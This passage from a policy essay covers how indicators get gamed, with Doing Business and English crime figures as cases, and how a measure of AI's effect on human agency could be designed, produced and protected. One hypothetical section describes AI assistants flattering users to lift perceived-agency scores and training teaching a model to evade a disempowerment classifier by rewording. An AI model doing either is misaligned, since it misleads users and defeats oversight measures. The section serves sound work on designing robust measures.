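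Governments cared about the ranking, which made front pages and featured in election campaigns. The Bank's evaluators linked it to 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion. Some governments made useful reforms to improve their rank. Others changed minor technical details that counted in the index, or rejected sound advice from the Bank's experts because it conflicted with the index's emphasis on deregulation. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed experts how to answer. The Bank also sold advice on improving scores to countries it was ranking, including China and Saudi Arabia.

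Even honest reforms could disappoint because of causal failure, where improving a score doesn't improve the outcomes correlated with it. Most of the research behind the index showed only that countries with better scores also did better in other ways, such as having less corruption. Alfaro and colleagues cite a review which found that most reforms making it easier to register very small businesses increased the number of registered firms only modestly, if at all.

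The manipulation that ended the World Bank's Doing Business ranking happened inside the Bank. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reconstruct it from emails and interviews in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, a report by the law firm WilmerHale. In October 2017, the final draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China had improved, but countries with similar scores had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining for months that the ranking did not reflect their reforms, and the Bank was trying to raise more capital from its members, including China.

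Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. According to the investigators, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for a calculation using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results. That method would have helped competing countries too, so staff looked for data points they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They changed three, and China returned to 78th.

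| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three data points, on starting a business, credit law and taxes | From 85th to 78th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | A point added for the treatment of debts, and less time counted for a new tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Less time counted for a similar tax, to match the Saudi change | No change in rank |
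| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms left out | Lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved |

Machen and colleagues found no evidence that Kim directly ordered the changes to China's data, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, as reported in Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. The Fund's board later decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

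The internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the *Doing Business* team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had manipulated it. They feared retaliation and did not report it until June 2020, more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data. Paul Romer, the economist who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, notes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had earlier expressed concern about how easy the rankings were to manipulate.

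The World Bank at first planned to correct the data and continue the report (World Bank 2020), but discontinued it nine months later (World Bank 2021). Its replacement, Business Ready, began in 2024 with 50 economies and separate results for regulations, public services and operational efficiency, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Business Ready adds surveys of firms to the experts' answers, and in its *General Methodology* the World Bank promises to publish data detailed enough for others to replicate the results. *Business Ready 2025* covers 101 economies, and a fuller edition is due in 2026.

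Alfaro and colleagues had advised the Bank to stop publishing an overall index and country ranks because these encouraged interference. But officials still like ranks. For example, in The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, the head of a Philippine agency presents his country's rank of 53rd out of 101 as evidence of its competitiveness.

### Crime figures in England and Wales

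Thousands of small decisions distorted police crime figures in England and Wales, whereas *Doing Business* involved a few altered figures and a few senior people. In 2014 the police inspectorate compared reports from the public with what officers had recorded, and estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The shares were higher for violent offences (33%) and sexual offences (26%). The inspectors blamed poor training and supervision as well as pressure to meet targets in some forces, so not all the missing crimes resulted from gaming.

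An earlier warning came from the national survey of crime victims, which showed crime falling more slowly than the police figures did. The UK Statistics Authority had already withdrawn the police figures' status as official "National Statistics". Recorded violence then rose for several years, partly because the police got better at recording it.

### How an agency indicator could be gamed

No national indicator of AI's effect on agency exists, so none has been gamed. The examples below are hypothetical, based on the earlier cases.

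Developers could have a reason to want good scores. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI says its current models do not fully meet the new Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. To train models toward a value, a company needs a way to score them on it, and a published measure of agency would be an obvious candidate. If the measure were sound, this could benefit users by rewarding companies for building assistants that leave people more capable.

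Perceived agency would be the easiest measure to raise. An assistant could tell a man that the business plan it wrote for him was his own idea and that he had a gift for strategy. He would probably report feeling more capable, even if he could not explain the plan to a bank.

A classifier that looks for disempowering conversations can also be gamed. Sharma and colleagues' classifier, for example, flags unjustified certainty about another person's feelings. A model trained to score lower on this classifier could learn to say instead that all the signs point one way. The user would be just as convinced, but the classifier might not flag the conversation. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training rewards whatever lowers the score.

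Confirmation steps could produce an extremal failure. One request for approval before an AI agent sends money probably makes people think. If the developer adds a request before each of 50 routine actions, the share of actions with human approval rises to 100%, but people stop reading the requests and may approve the payment without checking it. Measures of rubber-stamping could detect this if they cover private users as well as officials.

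Governments could change what the indicator covers. Suppose a country scores 70, 68, 66, 64 and 32 in five areas of agency, for an average of 60, and the 32 is for getting automated decisions reversed. If the government drops that area as "not comparable", the average rises to 67. It can be hard to tell this from an honest revision. *Doing Business* stopped counting its indicator on employment rules in the ranking after critics objected that it treated protection for workers only as a cost. Their objection was reasonable, but Alfaro and colleagues think removing the topic from the report entirely was a mistake.

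Schools could teach to the test. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. A school system judged on unassisted writing could drill pupils in one type of letter. Scores would rise, but pupils might still be unable to write any other kind without AI.

The other two types of failure can happen without bad faith. If an education ministry tests 40 AI tutors on small groups and buys the one with the best result, it should expect a smaller benefit than the trial showed. The ministry might also notice that skilled officials override AI recommendations more often than others, and so require every official to override one in ten. That would raise the override rate without making anyone more skilled.

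People could also push an indicator down. A union opposed to automation might encourage its members to report little control over their work. Campbell expected campaigns of this kind once people knew how a survey's results would be used. A government that wanted to show progress might seek a low baseline. For instance, it could give the first skill test with little notice and the second after months of practice.

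### Defences and their costs

Independent collection would have prevented much of what happened to the English and Welsh crime figures, because police forces were recording the numbers by which others judged them. The victim survey worked as a check because no force could alter it. Similarly, AI developers should not score their own products, and ministries should not test their own officials. But independence is expensive, and outsiders can't rate private conversations without the AI company's help. The publisher also needs protection from conflicts of interest. The World Bank wanted China's support for its funding, although it had no direct stake in whether China ranked 78th or 85th. A statistical office that depends on AI companies for data or money would have a similar conflict.

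Keeping questions secret makes it harder to teach to the test, and replacing some of them each year limits the damage from leaks. The office can then compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones of equal difficulty. If scores rise from 60 to 68 on questions in their fourth year of use but reach only 61 on new ones, most of the gain comes from familiarity. Replacing questions works for skill tests and hidden audit cases, but is less useful for survey questions about control, which must keep the same wording to be comparable over time.

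Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Alfaro and colleagues wanted the World Bank to publish its questionnaires, anonymised answers and computer code, which is good advice for an opinion survey but would ruin a skill test. An office could publish test questions when it retires them, but replacing too many at once would break the series. According to an LSE blog post, countries' ranks in *Doing Business* swung widely partly because the Bank often changed its method, as it did for nine of ten indicator categories in 2015.

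Using several measures makes gaming harder only if no single change or team can move them all. *Doing Business* had 41 indicators, but the same team controlled the data for all of them and combined them into one rank. This gave anyone who wanted to raise a country's score more numbers to change, and three small changes moved China seven places. A better combination for AI would be a survey of perceived agency, a supervised skill test and an audit of whether officials reverse mistaken decisions, each run by a different body. An AI system that flattered users would raise the survey result but not the other two. This approach costs more than a single survey, the results often don't give a simple answer, and politicians can still quote whichever result suits them.

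Audits can catch manipulation that gets past the other defences, but often late. The World Bank's auditors found 112 changes made to the data in three editions after the draft had been circulated within the Bank for comment. Nine lacked a sufficiently documented reason, the same nine that staff had reported as irregular. An auditor checking the records before publication could therefore have found the problem years earlier from the records alone.

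Locking the data before anyone calculates the results would be better still. The pressure over China's rank grew after Kim's office learned where China was likely to finish, and Machen and colleagues suggest keeping ranks within the team until the report is final. However, genuine errors found after the lock would have to wait for a published correction. Staff also need a safe way to report pressure to someone outside their chain of command, since auditors can't easily detect a threat made in a meeting.

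People have much less reason to game an indicator when no rewards depend on it. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted census figures more than voting figures, although elections had far more safeguards against fraud. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. An agency indicator should therefore not determine officials' bonuses, schools' budgets or which AI products a government buys.

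The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* recognises that indicators, and especially rankings, are powerful motivators of reform. An indicator with no reward or rank attached has less influence, and a government may ignore a bad result.

A reasonable compromise is to let a bad result trigger an investigation but not a penalty. For example, if unassisted reading scores fell by five points in one region, the government would have to pay for a new test there, with different questions and examiners, and publish the results. Officials could still inflate the first score to avoid an investigation, but they would have less to gain than if their budget depended on the score.

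## How governments take up, use and drop indicators

A bad result can trigger an investigation only if a government still publishes the figure and somebody has a duty to respond to it. Most social statistics never get that far. Judith Innes, an American planning researcher, studied some that did. Her doctoral thesis, *Social Indicator Design and Use* (written under the name de Neufville, 1972), treats a statistic as an indicator only when someone uses it to comment on the state of society or to decide what to do. It compares the American unemployment rate with standard budgets, which are priced lists of the goods and services a family needs for a given standard of living. Her later book, *Knowledge and Public Policy* (Innes, 1989), adds crime rates.

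### Why the unemployment rate lasted

After the muddled census of 1930, officials and researchers spent about ten years defining unemployment. They settled on counting people who had no work and were looking for it. Users disagreed about marginal cases, such as workers on a short layoff, but most roughly agreed on the idea, and interviewers could ask people what they had been doing.

The Employment Act of 1946 then committed the federal government to promoting employment, required the President to report on unemployment every year, and created two bodies that needed the data, the Council of Economic Advisers and a joint committee of Congress. Congress had little enthusiasm for statistics at the time, and a House committee had turned down the President's requests for statistical programmes in 1944 and 1945. But members of both parties feared a return to the Depression, and an employment policy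 required a measure of employment. Private agreements can also make an indicator matter more. In 1948 General Motors and the car workers' union agreed to adjust wages using the official consumer price index, which made many more people care about how the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated it, according to *Clague*, a chapter in a history of the Bureau.

People also trusted the agencies that produced the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau ran no employment programmes, so they had less reason to want a particular result, and they called in outsiders when something went wrong. In January 1954 the Census Bureau tested a new sample alongside the old one, and the new sample showed about 25% more unemployment. Three outside experts concluded that the new figure was better. The interviewers on the old sample were about to lose their jobs and had grown careless,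 and it takes more care to establish that someone is unemployed than to establish that they have a job. The gap began to close once the interviewers realised their work was being checked.

This openness helped in 1961, when a *Reader's Digest* article suggested that officials were inflating unemployment to justify new federal programmes. The Secretary of Labor, Arthur Goldberg, had made the charge easier to believe by presenting the monthly figure himself, alongside policy announcements. Congress held two sets of hearings, and President Kennedy appointed a committee to investigate. Unions, the Chamber of Commerce and academics defended the figures, which some of them had advised on for years. The government enlarged the sample and tightened some definitions, and de Neufville thinks the indicator ended up stronger.

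Once an indicator has this much authority, people pay less attention to whatever it leaves out. Since 1967 the unemployment rate has excluded people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none, which made it hard to interest the public in them. The FBI's crime figures had similar authority with less justification. They were the only national source on crime until the 1970s, but Cobb and Rixford note that even homicide was defined differently in different jurisdictions. An official indicator of human agency that relied on people knowing when they had dealt with AI could become just as authoritative, and it would miss people who didn't know that an automated score had pushed their benefit claim down the queue.

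### Why the standard budget did not

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also produced standard budgets, which are older than the unemployment rate. Unions used them in wage disputes and welfare agencies used them to set benefits. Yet by 1972 the Nixon administration was trying to abolish them, and few people defended them. The last budgets from the Bureau's family budget programme date from 1981 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001).

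The main problem was that a standard budget contains an answer to the political question of how much a family ought to have. Anyone who accepts the figure has more or less accepted the goal, whereas politicians can agree on the unemployment rate and still argue about whether 3%, 4% or 5% is acceptable. The budget also depended on a series of expert choices, about diet and housing for example, that few users could follow. No law made the government responsible for adequate incomes. Most users were middle-ranking officials in scattered agencies, who never formed a national lobby.

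The federal poverty line had a similar weakness. The government declared it in the mid-1960s, and in 1969 it was $3,721 for a family of four, while the typical respondent to a Gallup poll said such a family needed at least about $5,300. De Neufville took this as evidence that governments can't create an indicator by decree. But the line has lasted about sixty years, largely because federal programmes use versions of it to decide who qualifies for help. This suggests that tying an indicator firmly to decisions can keep it in use even when people dispute the concept behind it.

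A general index of human agency would be much like the standard budget. It would imply a view of how independent people ought to be, experts would choose its cut-offs, and no law makes a government responsible for its citizens' agency. A narrower figure would be closer to the unemployment rate. An office could publish the share of appeals against automated benefit refusals that an official reviewed within a month. Most people would understand this figure, the benefits office would be responsible for it, and parliament could argue about whether 60% was good enough.

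De Neufville would expect parliament to ask for an indicator of AI's effect on human agency before any minister did, because legislators can use it to criticise the government. She also advised starting with a single indicator and a current controversy rather than a complete system, which would require a government to give up too much control over what counts as a problem.

### What wellbeing measures changed

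Three governments have gone further than most in adopting measures of wellbeing, which is a similarly broad and disputed concept.

| Country | What it set up | Clearest effect on decisions | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A national programme, announced in 2010, with regular survey questions on life satisfaction, purpose, happiness and anxiety | Treasury guidance in 2021 on counting life satisfaction when appraising projects | The What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which promoted use of the evidence, closed in 2024 |
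| New Zealand | A "wellbeing budget" in 2019, then a 2020 law requiring wellbeing objectives in the budget process and regular Treasury reports | NZ$1.9 billion for mental health in the 2019 budget | A new government dropped the label and in 2025 proposed taking the requirements out of the law |
| Bhutan | A Gross National Happiness index with 33 indicators in nine areas, and a tool for screening policies | Officials screened major policies before approval | The commission that did the screening lost its separate existence in a reorganisation that began in 2022 |

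The British change is the least visible and perhaps the most durable. The Treasury's guidance values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. If a project raised the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for a year, officials could count a benefit of £1.3 million. They can therefore use the survey in routine decisions without a minister's attention. But departments don't have to use the method, so its influence depends on how often they choose to.

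New Zealand's reforms were more ambitious, but it is hard to show that the wellbeing data changed how the government spent money. A government inquiry had already called for more spending on mental health in 2018, and ministers might well have provided it in an ordinary budget. The law also depended on one side of politics, because the centre-right parties were never as committed to the wellbeing requirements. The American Employment Act, by contrast, had support from conservatives and liberals, and later governments of both parties kept using its institutions.

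The share of people classed as happy in Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index, which uses the Alkire-Foster method, rose from about 41% in 2010 to 48% in 2022. Bhutan's tool for screening policy proposals probably had more direct influence than the index. In a frequently told example, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining the World Trade Organization before they scored the proposal against happiness criteria, and 19 opposed it afterwards. This shows that a structured list of questions can change officials' minds, though not that the second vote was wiser. The exercise also required no national statistics. A government could ask similar questions about AI before it automated a service, such as whether people could still get a decision reversed.

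The United Nations is trying to agree on a small number of indicators to complement GDP that every country could use. In September 2024 its members called for an independent expert group to recommend them. The Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025, and its recommendations were due during the General Assembly session that ended in September 2026. Governments would then have to negotiate what to adopt. Because the indicators have to work everywhere, the process favours subjects on which most countries already have data, unlike AI's effect on agency.

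At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Indicators*, Geoff Mulgan, who had worked for the British prime minister Tony Blair, said that having authoritative public bodies to use the data matters as much as the data itself. His example was the independent British institute that judges whether medical treatments are worth their cost. He also warned against tying indicators too closely to policy, because researchers need the same series for decades while governments' needs keep changing. For an indicator of human agency, a law could fix the publication dates and require ministers to respond to the results in parliament, but let each government decide how to respond.

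### Advocates, neutral statisticians and a dismissal

The people who produce an indicator have to decide whether to take sides openly. Massachusetts tried both approaches within five years of setting up its labour statistics bureau in 1869. Its first directors, Henry Oliver and George McNeill, believed that wages were below the true value of labour, and collected figures to prove it. Mass Moments' *Massachusetts Bureau of Labor Statistics is Established* describes a study from this period that found at least 25,000 children in the state were growing up with little or no education. Partly because of the bureau's work, the legislature restricted factory work by women and children in 1874.

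By then both directors had gone. Manufacturers and property owners complained that the bureau was forcing its facts to fit its theories, and the Labor Reform party, which might have defended it, collapsed in 1872. The next year the governor appointed Carroll Wright, a former state senator with no ties to the labour movement. Wright promised to publish the facts whichever party they helped, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still quotes his phrase "the fearless publication of the facts". He later served as the first federal Commissioner of Labor, from 1885 to 1905 (Leiby, 1960, *Carroll Wright and Labor Reform*). *The First Hundred Years* recounts that when reformers wanted the federal bureau to campaign for their cause, he refused to make it an "instrument of propagandism".

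In its biography of Wright, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that his predecessors' activism almost destroyed the Massachusetts bureau. The federal bureau traces its own neutrality to Wright, so it has some reason to tell the story this way, and the advocates did help to win a law. But Wright's approach produced an institution that could keep collecting data under governments of either party, which a long series on AI would need. His neutrality had limits, since someone still had to choose which facts to collect. A statistical office can deal with this by publishing the reasons for its choices and leaving unions, companies and campaigners to argue over the results.

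In 2025, the neutrality of the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not protect it from political attack. On 1 August, after a weak employment report, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said the figures were "rigged". *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that he offered no evidence. One of his examples was that the Bureau had overstated job growth by about 818,000 before the 2024 election. But the Bureau itself had announced that correction in August 2024, over two months before the vote, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to help the party in power. The Senate confirmed a successor, the career economist Brett Matsumoto, by 51 votes to 47 a year after the dismissal.

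Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, estimate what such an episode costs. Measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply after the dismissal, and earlier research links such uncertainty to weaker economic activity. From this they calculate what they call a back-of-the-envelope figure: keeping the public's trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every dollar of the Bureau's budget. The weak jobs report came out on the same day as the dismissal and may have caused some of the uncertainty. Groshen is also a former head of the Bureau.

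Pressure can also be less dramatic. In April 1971 the US government ended the press conferences at which its statisticians explained the monthly unemployment figures. Congress replaced them with monthly hearings, so the statisticians could still explain the figures in public. Outsiders find it harder to defend budgets. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau have both lost many staff, and that replacing their expertise will take time.

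An agency indicator would be easier to suppress than jobs figures. Investors quickly notice if employment data look unreliable, but no market depends on how many people can still write a letter without AI. The indicator would need protection from the start, including release dates that ministers can't move and a published explanation whenever the statistics office drops a question.

### Paternalism and verdicts on AI

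Some people would have good reason to worry about a government that measures their agency. A ministry might find that pensioners who fill in benefit forms with a chatbot are getting worse at doing it alone, and use that statistic to justify banning chatbots from the process to protect their independence. If many of those pensioners then failed to claim at all, the ban would have reduced their agency.

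People could also treat a single index as a verdict on AI as a whole. Opponents would quote it when it fell and companies when it rose, but the number might combine better access to medical advice with less control over work schedules, so neither side would learn which systems to change.

Leaving agency unmeasured also affects debates about AI, because governments and companies already publish figures on adoption, investment and productivity that can shape those debates, while there are none for agency. De Neufville noticed the same effect after 1946, when aspects of unemployment that the official rate did not cover, such as part-time unemployment, were less likely to enter policy discussions. Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon whom she cites, overstated the importance of measurement in thinking that governments generally don't tackle a problem until they can measure it. Cobb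 and Rixford point out that researchers developed good measures of noise in the 1970s and linked it to stress, but governments did little about it. Still, a lack of figures does make a loss of agency easier to deny, which suits a company whose product makes people dependent, or a department that wants to save money on human reviewers. It can also suit campaigners against AI, because it makes gains in agency easier to ignore, such as the large ones deaf people have had from live captioning.

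The better response to the risk of paternalism is to apply the indicator to the government's own proposals. Before banning chatbots from benefit forms, the ministry would have to test the ban in a few areas and publish its effects on the number of successful claims and on people's unaided skills. Separate results for health advice, work and public services would also make it harder to present the figures as a verdict on AI in general. The office should publish scores without deciding how much independence is enough, because similar decisions about what is enough made standard budgets so controversial.

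### What two AI frameworks measure

The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks countries on subjects that include human oversight and access to redress, but its indicators do not appear to measure AI's effect on human agency directly. The second edition has 17 indicators of government policy, five of civil society's involvement and 15 of "enabling conditions", plus a penalty for governments that use AI systems posing unacceptable risks (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, *Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2026).

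The policy indicators record legal and policy frameworks and government initiatives, so a country can earn points for a rule that guarantees human review of automated decisions, whether or not anyone receives a review. Suppose two countries adopt the same rule and fund the same training for officials, but 60% of people who ask for a review receive it within a month in one country and 2% do in the other. The two countries could still score the same on this indicator. Some of the enabling conditions do describe people's lives, such as the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet, but they don't estimate what AI has changed.

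Adeleke and colleagues set out to build an index of governance, so a government shouldn't cite a high rank as evidence that its citizens have kept control. The index would be most useful alongside data on outcomes, because researchers could then check whether countries with rules on human review reverse more mistaken decisions.

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues proposed in 2025, is closer to measuring independence. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, summarise its three parts:

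- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk.
- Coping capacity covers the resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

For an outage in an AI system that pays benefits, the indicators might be the share of claims that depend on the system (vulnerability), the number of staff who can process claims by hand (coping capacity), and a legal duty to hold drills (adaptive capacity). Unlike tests of individuals, these indicators cover whether the people with the skills work where they would be needed.

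The first version of the framework assessed Australia, using cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as examples. Simons and colleagues instead use it to ask how companies that deploy AI agents affect everyone else's resilience, and apply it to Microsoft's public documents. A company increases vulnerability when customers build its agents into critical infrastructure, and increases coping capacity when it gives customers tools for spotting failures quickly. Public documents show only what a company says it provides, so whether customers can use those tools in an emergency would still need to be tested. Resilience is also only one part of agency. A benefits office that uses a second AI system as its backup might cope very well with an outage even if its staff had not made any decisions for years.

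### Who could produce the figures

No existing body has everything an agency indicator needs.

| Producer | Mandate | Independence | Funding | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical offices | Official figures on the whole population | Often protected by law, though governments may appoint the head | Public and usually long-term, but open to cuts | Household surveys and some government records |
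| AI safety institutes | Testing advanced AI, mainly for severe risks | Usually part of government | Public, and dependent on current priorities | AI models, sometimes before release |
| OECD and UNDP | Comparing countries and advising governments | Separate from any one government, but answerable to members | Mostly from governments | International surveys and national statistics |
| Universities | Whatever their researchers choose to study | High, unless a company controls the data or money | Mostly grants lasting a few years | Experiments, volunteers' chat histories and data obtained by law |
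| AI companies | Making and selling products | Low when they assess themselves | Ample, but they can stop at any time | Full records of how people use their own products |

Statistical offices are the best choice to publish the main figures because they can sample people who never use AI, have experience keeping survey questions consistent over time, and don't sell or regulate the technology. They know less about the AI systems themselves, so an AI safety institute could help by testing whether popular assistants encourage users to hand over important decisions. But an institute would be a poor publisher of the whole indicator, because several have moved toward national security work and an institute may answer to a ministry that also promotes AI.

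The OECD and UNDP could make the results comparable between countries. The OECD already runs supervised skill tests, and UNDP has asked people in 21 countries about control over their lives. But international bodies tend to track the adoption of their own recommendations. For example, the OECD.AI Index, which Adeleke and colleagues list among similar projects, monitors how far countries have carried out the OECD's AI principles. Universities are better placed to develop new measures and criticise official ones. With stable funding, they can also run a long series, as the University of Chicago has done with the General Social Survey.

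Company records are the hardest data to obtain. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal way to get unpublished data from large online platforms and search engines. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator decides whether to approve them and sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security.

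The law has three limitations for this purpose. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a chatbot without that designation can fall outside it. Researchers apply for data for a particular project, whereas an indicator needs the same data every year. The research must also concern "systemic risks", which include threats to fundamental rights and public debate, or ways of reducing those risks. A study of manipulation would probably qualify, but one on how chatbots help people understand their leases might not. As a result, indicators built on this access could record losses of agency in more detail than gains.

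A national law could require large AI providers to let a statistical office run a fixed classifier on a random sample of conversations each year. The office would choose both the classifier and the sample, work inside the company's systems, and take away only the totals. Outside researchers should be able to test the classifier on chats donated by volunteers, since the office could make mistakes.
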